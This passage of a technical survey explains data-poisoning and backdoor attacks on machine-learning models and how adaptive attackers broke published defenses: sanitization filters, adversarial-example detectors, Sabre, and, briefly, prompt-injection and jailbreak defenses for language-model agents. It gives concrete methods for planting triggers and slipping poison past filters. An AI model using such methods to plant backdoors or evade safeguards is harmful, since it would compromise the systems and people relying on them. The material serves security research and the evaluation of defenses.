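# How published defenses against data poisoning and backdoors have fared against attackers who know them

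## Poisoning, backdoors and what it means to break a defense

People who train machine-learning models often do not know where all of their training data came from. They scrape web pages, accept uploads from users, or download datasets that strangers assembled. In a data poisoning attack, someone changes or adds training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generates signatures for computer worms. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter.

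Researchers have proposed many defenses. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) counted 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025 on one branch of the problem alone in *SoK*, their survey of how researchers evaluate defenses. Many authors tested their defenses only against existing attacks, but an attacker who has read the defense paper can try a different one.

### Three goals

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained a simple classifier on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They copied an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's error on a separate set of images. In their example runs, adding this one image to the training data raised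 the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Those runs somewhat overstate the attack's strength. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reported a larger experiment with many runs, in which the same damage required poisoning 4–6% of the training data or more.

A subtler attacker wants the model to get one chosen input wrong and to work normally otherwise. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with pictures of frogs that carried the correct label, "frog". The method works on the latent representation of an image, meaning the numbers a network computes for it in an inner layer, usually the one before the output. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write it as a search for the image x that minimizes

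‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the latent representation of x, t is the input the attacker wants the network to misclassify, b is an ordinary frog picture, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the altered picture's latent representation toward the target's. The second keeps the picture looking like a frog, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. A network trained on such pictures tends to classify nearby representations as "frog", including the target's. Shafahi and colleagues needed one altered picture when the victim adapted an existing network to a new task, and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

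The third goal is a backdoor, which is behavior hidden in a model that appears only when the input carries a certain pattern, the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign detector that misread 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small yellow square. On unaltered signs, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. They then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

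A backdoor attacker has to tamper with both a model's training and its input. An adversarial example is an input altered at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong, and it can work even if nobody has tampered with the model.

### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers describe most backdoor experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, M/N for M altered examples out of N. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs.

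An experiment by Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, shows how little an attacker may need. The dataset was CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker stamps a small patch on 150 of them and relabels those 150 as one chosen class:

- poisoning rate: 150 / 50,000 = 0.3%
- attack success rate: 99.9%
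- clean accuracy: 91.5%, against 92.0% for a model trained without poison

The poisoned model assigns 999 out of 1,000 photographs with the patch to the attacker's class. On 10,000 ordinary photographs, it makes about 50 more mistakes than the unpoisoned model. Someone who checks only clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect poisoning, since another attack in the same experiment ended with a clean accuracy of 92.1%, slightly above the unpoisoned model's. The poisoning rate is also low for the field, since Abad and colleagues found that defense papers most often use rates of 1% and 5%.

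The relabeling makes this a "dirty-label" attack. An attacker who cannot change the labels has to use a "clean-label" attack, like the one with the frogs, and typically needs more poisoned examples to plant a backdoor.

A defense has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. Pushing the attack success rate to zero is easy if the resulting model can no longer classify anything. In tests on a 100-class dataset, Abad and colleagues saw some defenses suppress difficult triggers only by driving clean accuracy below 10%.

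### Where defenses act

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, sorts defenses into six families by technique. Grouping them by when the defender intervenes makes it easier to see who can use each defense.

- Before training, the defender filters the data and deletes suspicious points, which is called data sanitization.
- During training, the defender changes the learning procedure so that a few bad points have little influence.
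- After training, the defender inspects the finished model for a backdoor, or repairs it so that the backdoor stops working (backdoor removal).
- At test time, the defender screens incoming inputs and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger.

The line between the first two is blurry. Many filters train a throwaway model on the poisoned data, use its latent representations to decide what to delete, then train again on what remains. Abad and colleagues classify a well-known filter of this kind as "in-training", while NIST lists it as data sanitization. NIST's label is more useful here because the deletion happens before the final model is trained.

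By Abad and colleagues' count, nearly 60% of backdoor defenses act after training, 33% act during it, and few act only before it. (Their count has no separate class for test-time screening.) They regret the imbalance, since a defender who waits until after training must assume the attack has already succeeded. But defenders can't always choose when to act, because a company that downloads a finished model never sees the data, and a customer of an online training service may never see the model's weights.

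### Two kinds of attacker

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. For poisoning, the most important assumption is about who runs the training.

A data-only attacker can alter some of the training data but not the training process. For example, the attacker might upload doctored pictures to a website and wait for someone to collect them. Qi and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who controls a small part of the data that the victim uses to train a model from scratch.

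A training-control attacker runs or alters the training and hands over the finished model. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a user sends a network design and a dataset to a contractor, receives the trained weights, and accepts them if the model is accurate enough on some held-back images. Before returning the weights, the contractor can add poisoned data, change the learning rate, or set the weights by hand.

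Attacks that go by the same name can require different kinds of attacker. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning data, but in some of their digit experiments training converged only after they also changed its settings. That requires control over training, which a contractor has but an outsider who uploads pictures does not. Qi and colleagues later ran the same style of attack by poisoning data alone.

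The difference between training-control and data-only attackers grows once the attacker knows the defense. Suppose a defense measures some quantity that differs between poisoned and clean examples. A training-control attacker can add a term to the training objective that penalizes this difference, and let the optimizer remove it. A data-only attacker has to choose examples that will produce the same effect when someone else trains the model. This is much harder, so a successful training-control attack is weak evidence that a data-only attack would succeed. Qi and colleagues list six earlier defense-aware attacks and set them all aside because each assumed control over training.

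More power does not help an attacker with every goal. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to ruin overall accuracy gains nothing from being the contractor, because the user would test the bad model and reject it.

Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, falls between the two cases. A malicious participant fully controls its own data and updates but has no control over the server or anyone else's device.

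### Fixed attacks and worst-case attacks

Let D be a defense and P a particular way of poisoning. Let S(D, P) be the attacker's success when using P against D. For a backdoor, S would be the attack success rate that remains after the defense is applied. Let T be the set of everything the threat model allows the attacker to do, such as "alter any 1% of the training images in any way".

A non-adaptive evaluation picks an attack P₀ that someone designed without regard to D, and reports

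S(D, P₀)

An adaptive evaluation fixes D first, tells the attacker how it works, and asks for

max S(D, P), over all P in T

Because P₀ is a member of T, the first number can never be larger than the second. A non-adaptive test therefore gives only a lower bound on the attacker's best result, which may be much higher. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) argued early on, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against a known set of attacks cannot show that a new one will fail. They model poisoning as a game in which the attacker knows both the defender's algorithm and the clean data. They justify this with a principle from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret.

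Nobody can compute the maximum for a modern neural network. In practice, an "adaptive attack" is one attempt, or a handful, at finding a P that does well against D, so it too gives only a lower bound. If the attempt succeeds, it demonstrates a weakness in the defense. If it fails, either the defense is strong or the search was poor, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Upper bounds can also be calculated for some simple defenses. Steinhardt and colleagues did this approximately for the damage any attacker could do to a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. Their bounds hold only if the training data represents the test data well and the deletions barely change the clean part of the data.

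Recent papers often include an adaptive test as a supplement. The main experiments of *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) assume attackers who are unaware of the defense, and an appendix covers attackers who know it fully but can only inject data. The defense in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on networks learning poisoned examples faster than ordinary ones, so the informed attacker designs a trigger that slows this learning. The attack succeeds 99.99% of the time on an undefended model and 0% of the time after the defense. This is good evidence that the defense withstands that particular attack, but it comes from the people who built the defense, who had little incentive to keep looking for a stronger attack. NIST wants researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves, but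 concedes that this is so difficult and slow that many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be.

An attacker does not always need to know the defense to get past it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) presents an attack on models that predict a number rather than a class. The attack was designed for stealth in general and not tailored to any one defense, but it still got past existing defenses. In some cases the defended model performed worse than an unprotected one. An attack tailored to a specific defense could do at least as well.

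### Three outcomes

People mean quite different things when they say a defense "was broken". The following sections sort every result into one of three outcomes, which a hypothetical filter can illustrate. The filter deletes the 5% of images in each class furthest from the class average. Its designers claim that it stops anyone who can alter up to 1% of the training data.

A defense is broken if an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, defeats it within the threat model its inventors claimed it covers. Suppose a filter deletes the training images farthest from their class average, and its inventors claim this stops backdoor attacks that alter up to 1% of the images. An attacker who has read the paper alters 1% and picks a trigger so faint that the altered images stay near the average of their new class. The filter deletes unusual but clean images instead. If the attack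 still succeeds 95% of the time after the model is retrained, the defense is broken.

An out-of-scope defeat comes from an attacker with more power than the defense assumed. For example, a contractor might run the filter on clean data, as agreed, and then edit a backdoor into the finished weights, with an attack success rate of 99%. This is a serious risk for anyone who buys models from contractors, but it doesn't refute the inventors' claim about poisoned data, because they never claimed to protect against a dishonest trainer. An attack that altered 20% of the images would also be out of scope, because the defense assumed a smaller fraction.

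In a failed re-evaluation, a defense performs poorly in a new setting, without any new attack. For example, another laboratory might test the filter against the same attack its inventors used, but on a dataset with a thousand classes instead of ten. Each class is now small and varied, so its average is not very informative and the filter misses most of the poison. Better settings might fix this, or the method may only suit small datasets. Either way, the result shows how far the filter's original performance carries over to other data, but it doesn't show what a clever attacker could do.

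Real cases are harder to classify, mostly because the verdict depends on what the authors claimed. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a test-time defense for language models that uses a harmful request as a probe. If the user's text makes the model stop refusing the probe, the text probably contains a trigger. Its authors also tested the defense against an adversary who knows the probe. They added ten copies of the probe to the training data, each with the trigger inserted and a refusal as the answer, so that the model would keep refusing the probe even when the trigger was present. The detector's score fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The authors call this setting unrealistic, because a defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, and a probe may count as one if an attacker cannot prepare for the whole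 range of likely probes at once. The result is therefore an out-of-scope defeat if the probe stays secret, but a break if attackers can anticipate the probes.

The threshold for "defeat" is also a convention. Qi and colleagues counted a defense as defeated when the attack success rate stayed above 20% after the defense ran. An attacker who can try a face-recognition lock repeatedly, and needs to get past it only once, might be content with a much lower rate.

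## The earlier record: adversarial-example defenses

People who judge poisoning defenses often have in mind the record of defenses against adversarial examples. Since 2017, a few researchers have defeated more than thirty of those defenses.

Most of their attacks search with gradients. Let L(x, y) measure how wrong the model is about an image x whose true label is y. The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the error worse. The attacker repeats one update many times:

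x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here α is the step size, sign keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly after the attack.

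### Ten detectors

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the ten methods from the first seven papers that proposed such detectors.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. The designers had mostly tested against old, weak attacks. One detector, which reads the inner layers of the network, caught 99% of the adversarial examples those attacks produced. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

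Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples and found that an attacker who knew the detector could get past every one. Some of the detectors were separate neural networks that labeled each input "natural" or "adversarial". Carlini and Wagner merged one of these with the original digit classifier into a single classifier with eleven classes, the ten digits plus "adversarial", and ran a standard attack that aimed for a wrong digit. The attack succeeded every time. The detector raised the average distortion, the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one, only from 2.05 to 2.31. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

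One detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of handwritten digits. The difference was real, but it came from the images' borders, which are almost always pure black in this dataset and which standard attacks happen to change. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The hardest detector to beat runs the network many times, with random units switched off each time, and rejects an input when the answers disagree too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the eleven-class trick, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Had they stopped there, they might have reported a fairly good defense. But they found that the detector's score varied over several orders of magnitude, so the optimizer could not balance it against the other terms. They then tried to fool many fixed random versions of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On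 CIFAR-10 the required distortion rose about fivefold, although the changes remained invisible to people. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defenses from a whole conference instead of a single type of defense. The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 13 defense papers, according to the slides for a related talk, *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018). Nine of them claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine under the papers' own threat models, and broke six completely and one partially.

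Those seven defenses shared a weakness called obfuscated gradients. A defense has obfuscated gradients when its design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original image. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, so the defense looks robust. Athalye and colleagues found three ways this happens and a way for an attacker to overcome each.

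- A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step such as rounding that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real defense forwards to get the model's answer, but puts a smooth stand-in in place of the awkward step when computing the gradient. They named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
- A stochastic gradient changes from run to run, because the defense randomizes the network or the input. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
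- A vanishing or exploding gradient appears when the defense feeds a network's output back into it over and over. The gradient has to pass through so many layers that it shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. The attacker rewrites the image in terms of another variable, so that the loop drops out of the calculation.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses, replaces each color value x, between 0 and 1, with a row of binary digits. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if x is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If an attacker changes the value to 0.68, the row stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from it. At 0.71, the seventh digit changes to 1. The encoding's derivative is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

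The designers knew this and built an attack specifically for their binary codes. Under that attack, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a model with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy. Adding adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples to learn to classify them correctly, raised this to 80%.

In the paper's own tests, adversarial examples made for a different model and copied over cut the combined defense's accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign. An attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who can't, because they can ignore the extra information. If the better-informed attack does worse, its search for adversarial examples is failing.

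Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding, for the gradient calculation only, with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66, the stand-in gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. It resembles the original, since rounding every positive number up to 1 recovers the thermometer code. But each of its first six entries rises steadily with x, which gives the attacker a slope to use. The model still classifies images with the real encoding, so the attack has to succeed against the actual defense.

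With encoding alone, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. With encoding and adversarial training combined, it fell from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without encoding. Adding the encoding weakened adversarial training because the model was trained against a weak attack and never learned to withstand a strong one.

One of the other defenses in the set resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their best attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible, but an attack that averaged over the randomness reduced accuracy to zero. Another uses a generative model to make each image more like the model's training data. Its claimed accuracy was 46%, which the attack reduced to 9%. The defense that was only partially broken uses a similar method on handwritten digits, and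 the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

The other two of the nine defenses used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what their developers had claimed. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Its developers had already run the checks that would reveal an obfuscated gradient.

### Thirteen defenses, most of them already tested adaptively

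After 2018, researchers who wanted their defenses taken seriously began to attack those defenses themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, all but three of the thirteen had been tested by their own creators with an adaptive attack.

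Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen. These seven have results that are easiest to compare, all on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Main idea | Accuracy in authors' tests | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Train several networks, each on a different two-way split of the classes | 57% | under 5% |
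| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to make different mistakes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | Pull each class toward a fixed point in the latent representation | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images before classifying it | about 57% | 43.9% |

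The perturbation limit was about 0.031 in every row except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01. The last three results are worse than they look. Mixup inference scored barely above the 42.5% that the same model scored without it. ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training both scored below ordinary adversarial training, which is simpler. Still, Tramèr and colleagues said that the underlying ideas might have some merit, and that they objected to the evaluations.

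Unlike the 2018 study, this one needed no new attack techniques. Carlini wrote that the defenses had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, often because they made gradient descent hard for the attacker. The original evaluations made several kinds of mistakes. The evaluation of the ensemble diversity defense ran PGD for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and adding a second kind of attack reduced it to zero. In the error-correcting defense, a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable, and removing that chain accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

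Asymmetrical adversarial training had a subtler problem in its evaluation. The defense has a detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The original attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, although raising one was enough. This used up the small permitted change to the image on scores that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time and raised only its detector's score. They had expected the defense to survive because its authors seemed to have done everything right.

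The detector in "The Odds are Odd" failed for another reason. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the class scores change. PGD tends to produce examples that the model classifies with far too much confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest possible change leave images on the boundary between two classes. In both cases the scores change abnormally under noise, and the paper reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered the victim image until the model gave it nearly the same scores as an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

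### Why an attack suite is not enough

A standard attack that anyone can run would save the time it takes to repair each evaluation by hand. The best-known is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Its creators, Croce and Hein, ran it on more than 50 published models in 2020. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

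Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless argued that no automated tool can evaluate defenses comprehensively. Their thirteen breaks needed different objectives, optimizers and code repairs, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They also proposed an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. The automated tool AutoAttack had covered four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. Evaluators also can't apply it directly to defenses that reject inputs, such as the noise detector.

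In the notation of the previous section, AutoAttack is an unusually good P₀, but someone still chose it before seeing D.

### The defense that fell to one line of code

A case from 2024 suggests that not everyone had learned these lessons. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defense called Sabre, which cleans each image before classifying it. The paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defense.

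*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that some of the accuracies reported for a defense called Sabre were mathematically impossible. When ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray. No classifier can then tell the images apart, so accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. The Sabre paper reported more than 60%. It also reported higher accuracy on speech commands during an attack than without one. The explanation given was that Sabre removes noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that leaving the inputs unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the ones the paper had used.

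*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that Sabre appeared robust because its evaluation misused BPDA. Sabre's cleaning step already had a good gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with a crude approximation. After Carlini changed the one line responsible, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

The authors then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small edit:

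- They added a rounding step that was supposed to be smooth, but its gradient pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini inserted one function call to replace that gradient, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
- A 300-line revision rounded the inputs in a different place. Carlini disabled that line while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test. Accuracy was again 0%.
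- The fourth version had no rounding at all. This time PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini added a minus sign to make it step the other way, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

It seems fair to call Sabre a broken defense, in the sense used here, because a reader of the published paper would have expected protection against an informed attacker. The paper described Sabre as virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones, but its authors had only run AutoAttack and found that it did no better than PGD. They later told Carlini that they meant Sabre to resist only the particular attacks in the paper, a standard under which no new attack could ever count as breaking it.

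### Handing the job to an AI agent

The 2020 argument might not apply to an AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it, since the agent is not limited to a fixed attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents. The agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual perturbation limit. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on ordinary images.

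The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from real research projects and 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 real defenses. The agent worked in stages. On the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. A single gradient step produced a working attack on 13, and a full iterative attack succeeded on 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients at that last stage, the model never found the fix.

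These scores come from models current in early 2025. Agents have become far better at long software tasks since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do in December 2026. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses, so beating an implementation in the benchmark doesn't prove that the published method is broken.

Researchers have also used adaptive attacks to test defenses for language models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), by Zhan and colleagues, covers eight defenses against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports breaking twelve defenses against such hidden instructions and against prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In both studies,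 defenses that had looked strong against existing attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### How many, and out of how many

In a 2024 essay, Carlini reports having broken, alone or with others, over 30 published adversarial-example defenses and another dozen or so unpublished ones. Carlini and colleagues likewise write in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective.

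Adding up the defenses broken in individual studies gives a somewhat higher figure. Studies broke ten in 2017, seven in 2018 and thirteen in 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* also cites nine from a 2022 study and two attacks that each targeted one defense. Including Sabre brings the total to 42. But this includes partial breaks, several detectors that had appeared only as preprints, and one method whose authors said they never meant it as a defense. "More than thirty published defenses" is the safer total, and "about forty" is reasonable on a looser count.

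Neither figure is a failure rate for published defenses as a whole. While building their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples. Many of these defenses are small variations on adversarial training, and most have probably never faced a determined outside attacker. The thirteen defenses in the 2020 study were chosen to cover different ideas, not sampled at random. The 2018 study comes closest to a rate because it covered all nine defenses that met its criteria at one conference, and seven failed at least partly.

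### What made the record possible

The shared perturbation limit made these defenses much easier to check. Another researcher can directly test a claim like "47% accuracy at ε = 0.031", with no dispute afterwards about whether the attacker changed too much. The limit also lets readers spot some false claims without running an attack, as with Sabre and the gray squares.

The attacks also require little computation or money. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps on models that were already trained, whereas a poisoning attacker has to train a model to find out whether the poison worked. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. Defenses received less scrutiny when testing them required much more computation. For example, Tramèr and colleagues did not attack one version of ME-Net because its adversarial training needed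 about ten years of processor time.

Access to code improved over the period. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the designers had not released code, even when asked. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they tested. But public code is often not enough to reproduce a defense. *AutoAdvExBench* could reproduce only 46 of the 211 suitable papers that had public code, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

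The record also depends heavily on a few people. Carlini is an author of all three large studies, as well as the Sabre break and *AutoAdvExBench*. Carlini noted in 2020 that defense authors have little reason to break their own defenses, since someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Reviewers who could do it were scarce when each major machine-learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers. By 2024 Carlini thought that hundreds or even thousands of people had the necessary skills, and was puzzled that so few used them. The essay on Sabre offers dinner to the first person to break the next adversarial-example defense at a top security conference.

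## Filtering out unusual training points

Data sanitization, one of the oldest defenses against poisoning, deletes training points that look different from the clean data before the model is trained. The argument for it is that a poisoned point that looks just like the clean data will hardly change the model, so a harmful point must look different.

Early tests supported this argument. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) found that the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers produced points quite unlike genuine ones, and so proposed an outlier filter. It explained that the attacks' designers had put no limit on how detectable the points could be. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) added that limit and attacked five common filters.

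### Five ways to score a point

Koh and colleagues mostly study a defender who sorts examples into two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of numbers x, such as the word counts of an email. The defender trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies x by the sign of θ·x, where θ is a list of weights. Training minimizes the average loss ℓ = max(0, 1 − y θ·x), plus a small penalty on large weights.

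Before training, a filter computes a score s(x, y) for every example and deletes the highest-scoring 5% of each class. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of the two classes, and μ_y the average of the class x is labeled with.

- **Distance to the class center (L2):** s = ‖x − μ_y‖.
- **Slab:** s = |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|. This measures distance from the center only along the line that joins the two centers, since that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.
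- **Training loss:** s = ℓ(θ₀; x, y), where θ₀ is a model trained on all the data without filtering. The filter deletes the points that this model fits worst.
- **SVD (singular value decomposition):** s = ‖x − VVᵀx‖. The columns of V are the few directions that together account for 95% of the data's squared length, and the score is the part of x that lies outside them.
- **k nearest neighbors:** s = the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbor in the training set, with k = 5.

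The defender has to compute the centers, θ₀, V and the neighbors from the whole training set, including the poisoned points, because the defender doesn't know which points are clean.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker starts with n clean points, D, and adds a set P of εn poisoned ones. The full problem is:

maximize the test error of θ̂, over all sets P with |P| = εn

where F = the points whose scores, computed from D and P together, fall below the threshold

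and θ̂ = the weights with the lowest training loss on the points of D and P that lie in F

To judge a candidate P, the attacker has to work out which points the filter would keep and which model the defender would then train. Koh and colleagues made this manageable by requiring every poisoned point to lie inside F, so that the filter keeps them all, and by assuming that the filter deletes no clean points. They also replaced the count of test errors with the smoother test loss. The assumption about clean points slightly favors the defender, because an attacker might also make the filter delete useful data.

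### Piling points together

Suppose an attacker adds one very strange email to the training set. Its fifth-nearest neighbor is far away, so the nearest-neighbor filter gives it a high score and deletes it. If the attacker instead adds six identical copies, each copy has five neighbors at distance zero. Each therefore gets a score of zero, the lowest possible, and the filter keeps all six no matter how strange the email is.

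Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poisoned points at one location per class does not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM, even though scattering them gives the attacker more freedom. Each poisoned point that influences the SVM contributes −yx to the gradient of the training loss, so a group of these points with the same label contributes the same total as an equal number of copies of their average. If F is convex for each class, the average of permitted points is also permitted, so the copies pass the filter too. The proof treats F as fixed and allows fractional copies, so it describes practice closely but not exactly.

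A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. Placing many poisoned points together also helps against two of the other filters. A large cluster pulls one of the SVD filter's main directions toward itself, and fitting sixty points in one place lowers the preliminary model θ₀'s training loss more than fitting a single outlier does.

### Treating a filter as a constraint

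Placing many poisoned points at the same spot doesn't get them past the L2 and slab filters. If an attacker adds 3% to a class and places all the added points together at distance r from the class's center, the center moves toward them by only 0.03r/1.03, or about 3% of the distance, so they remain almost as far out as before.

However, this stability makes the two filters predictable. The attacker can compute the permitted region from the clean data and search inside it for the most harmful points. The search works like projected gradient descent, with the filter's threshold in place of the limit on pixel changes. Recomputing the region during the search raised the error on one dataset by only a few percentage points.

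Attacks on text data need an extra step because word counts are whole numbers. If the search yields 0.3 occurrences of a word, the attacker rounds to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. The expected count stays at 0.3, but the expected square of the count rises from 0.09 to 0.3. Over thousands of words, this increase can push an email outside the L2 limit. Koh and colleagues therefore applied the limit to the expected squared distance after rounding.

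### Three approximations

Even with these simplifications, the attacker can't solve the problem exactly, so Koh and colleagues built three attacks that each approximate a different part of it.

The **influence attack** moves the poisoned points uphill on the test loss. An exact gradient would require retraining the model after every small move. The attack instead estimates how much the trained weights would shift if a poisoned point x̃ moved slightly:

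∂θ̂/∂x̃ ≈ −H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Working with its inverse is slow, and the search can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

The **KKT attack** takes its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any optimum must satisfy. The attacker first picks a bad model, the "decoy", by training on the clean data plus copies of test points with flipped labels. The defender will learn exactly this model if the gradients of the training loss cancel out there:

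g(θ_decoy) + ε₊∇ℓ(θ_decoy; x₊, +1) + ε₋∇ℓ(θ_decoy; x₋, −1) = 0

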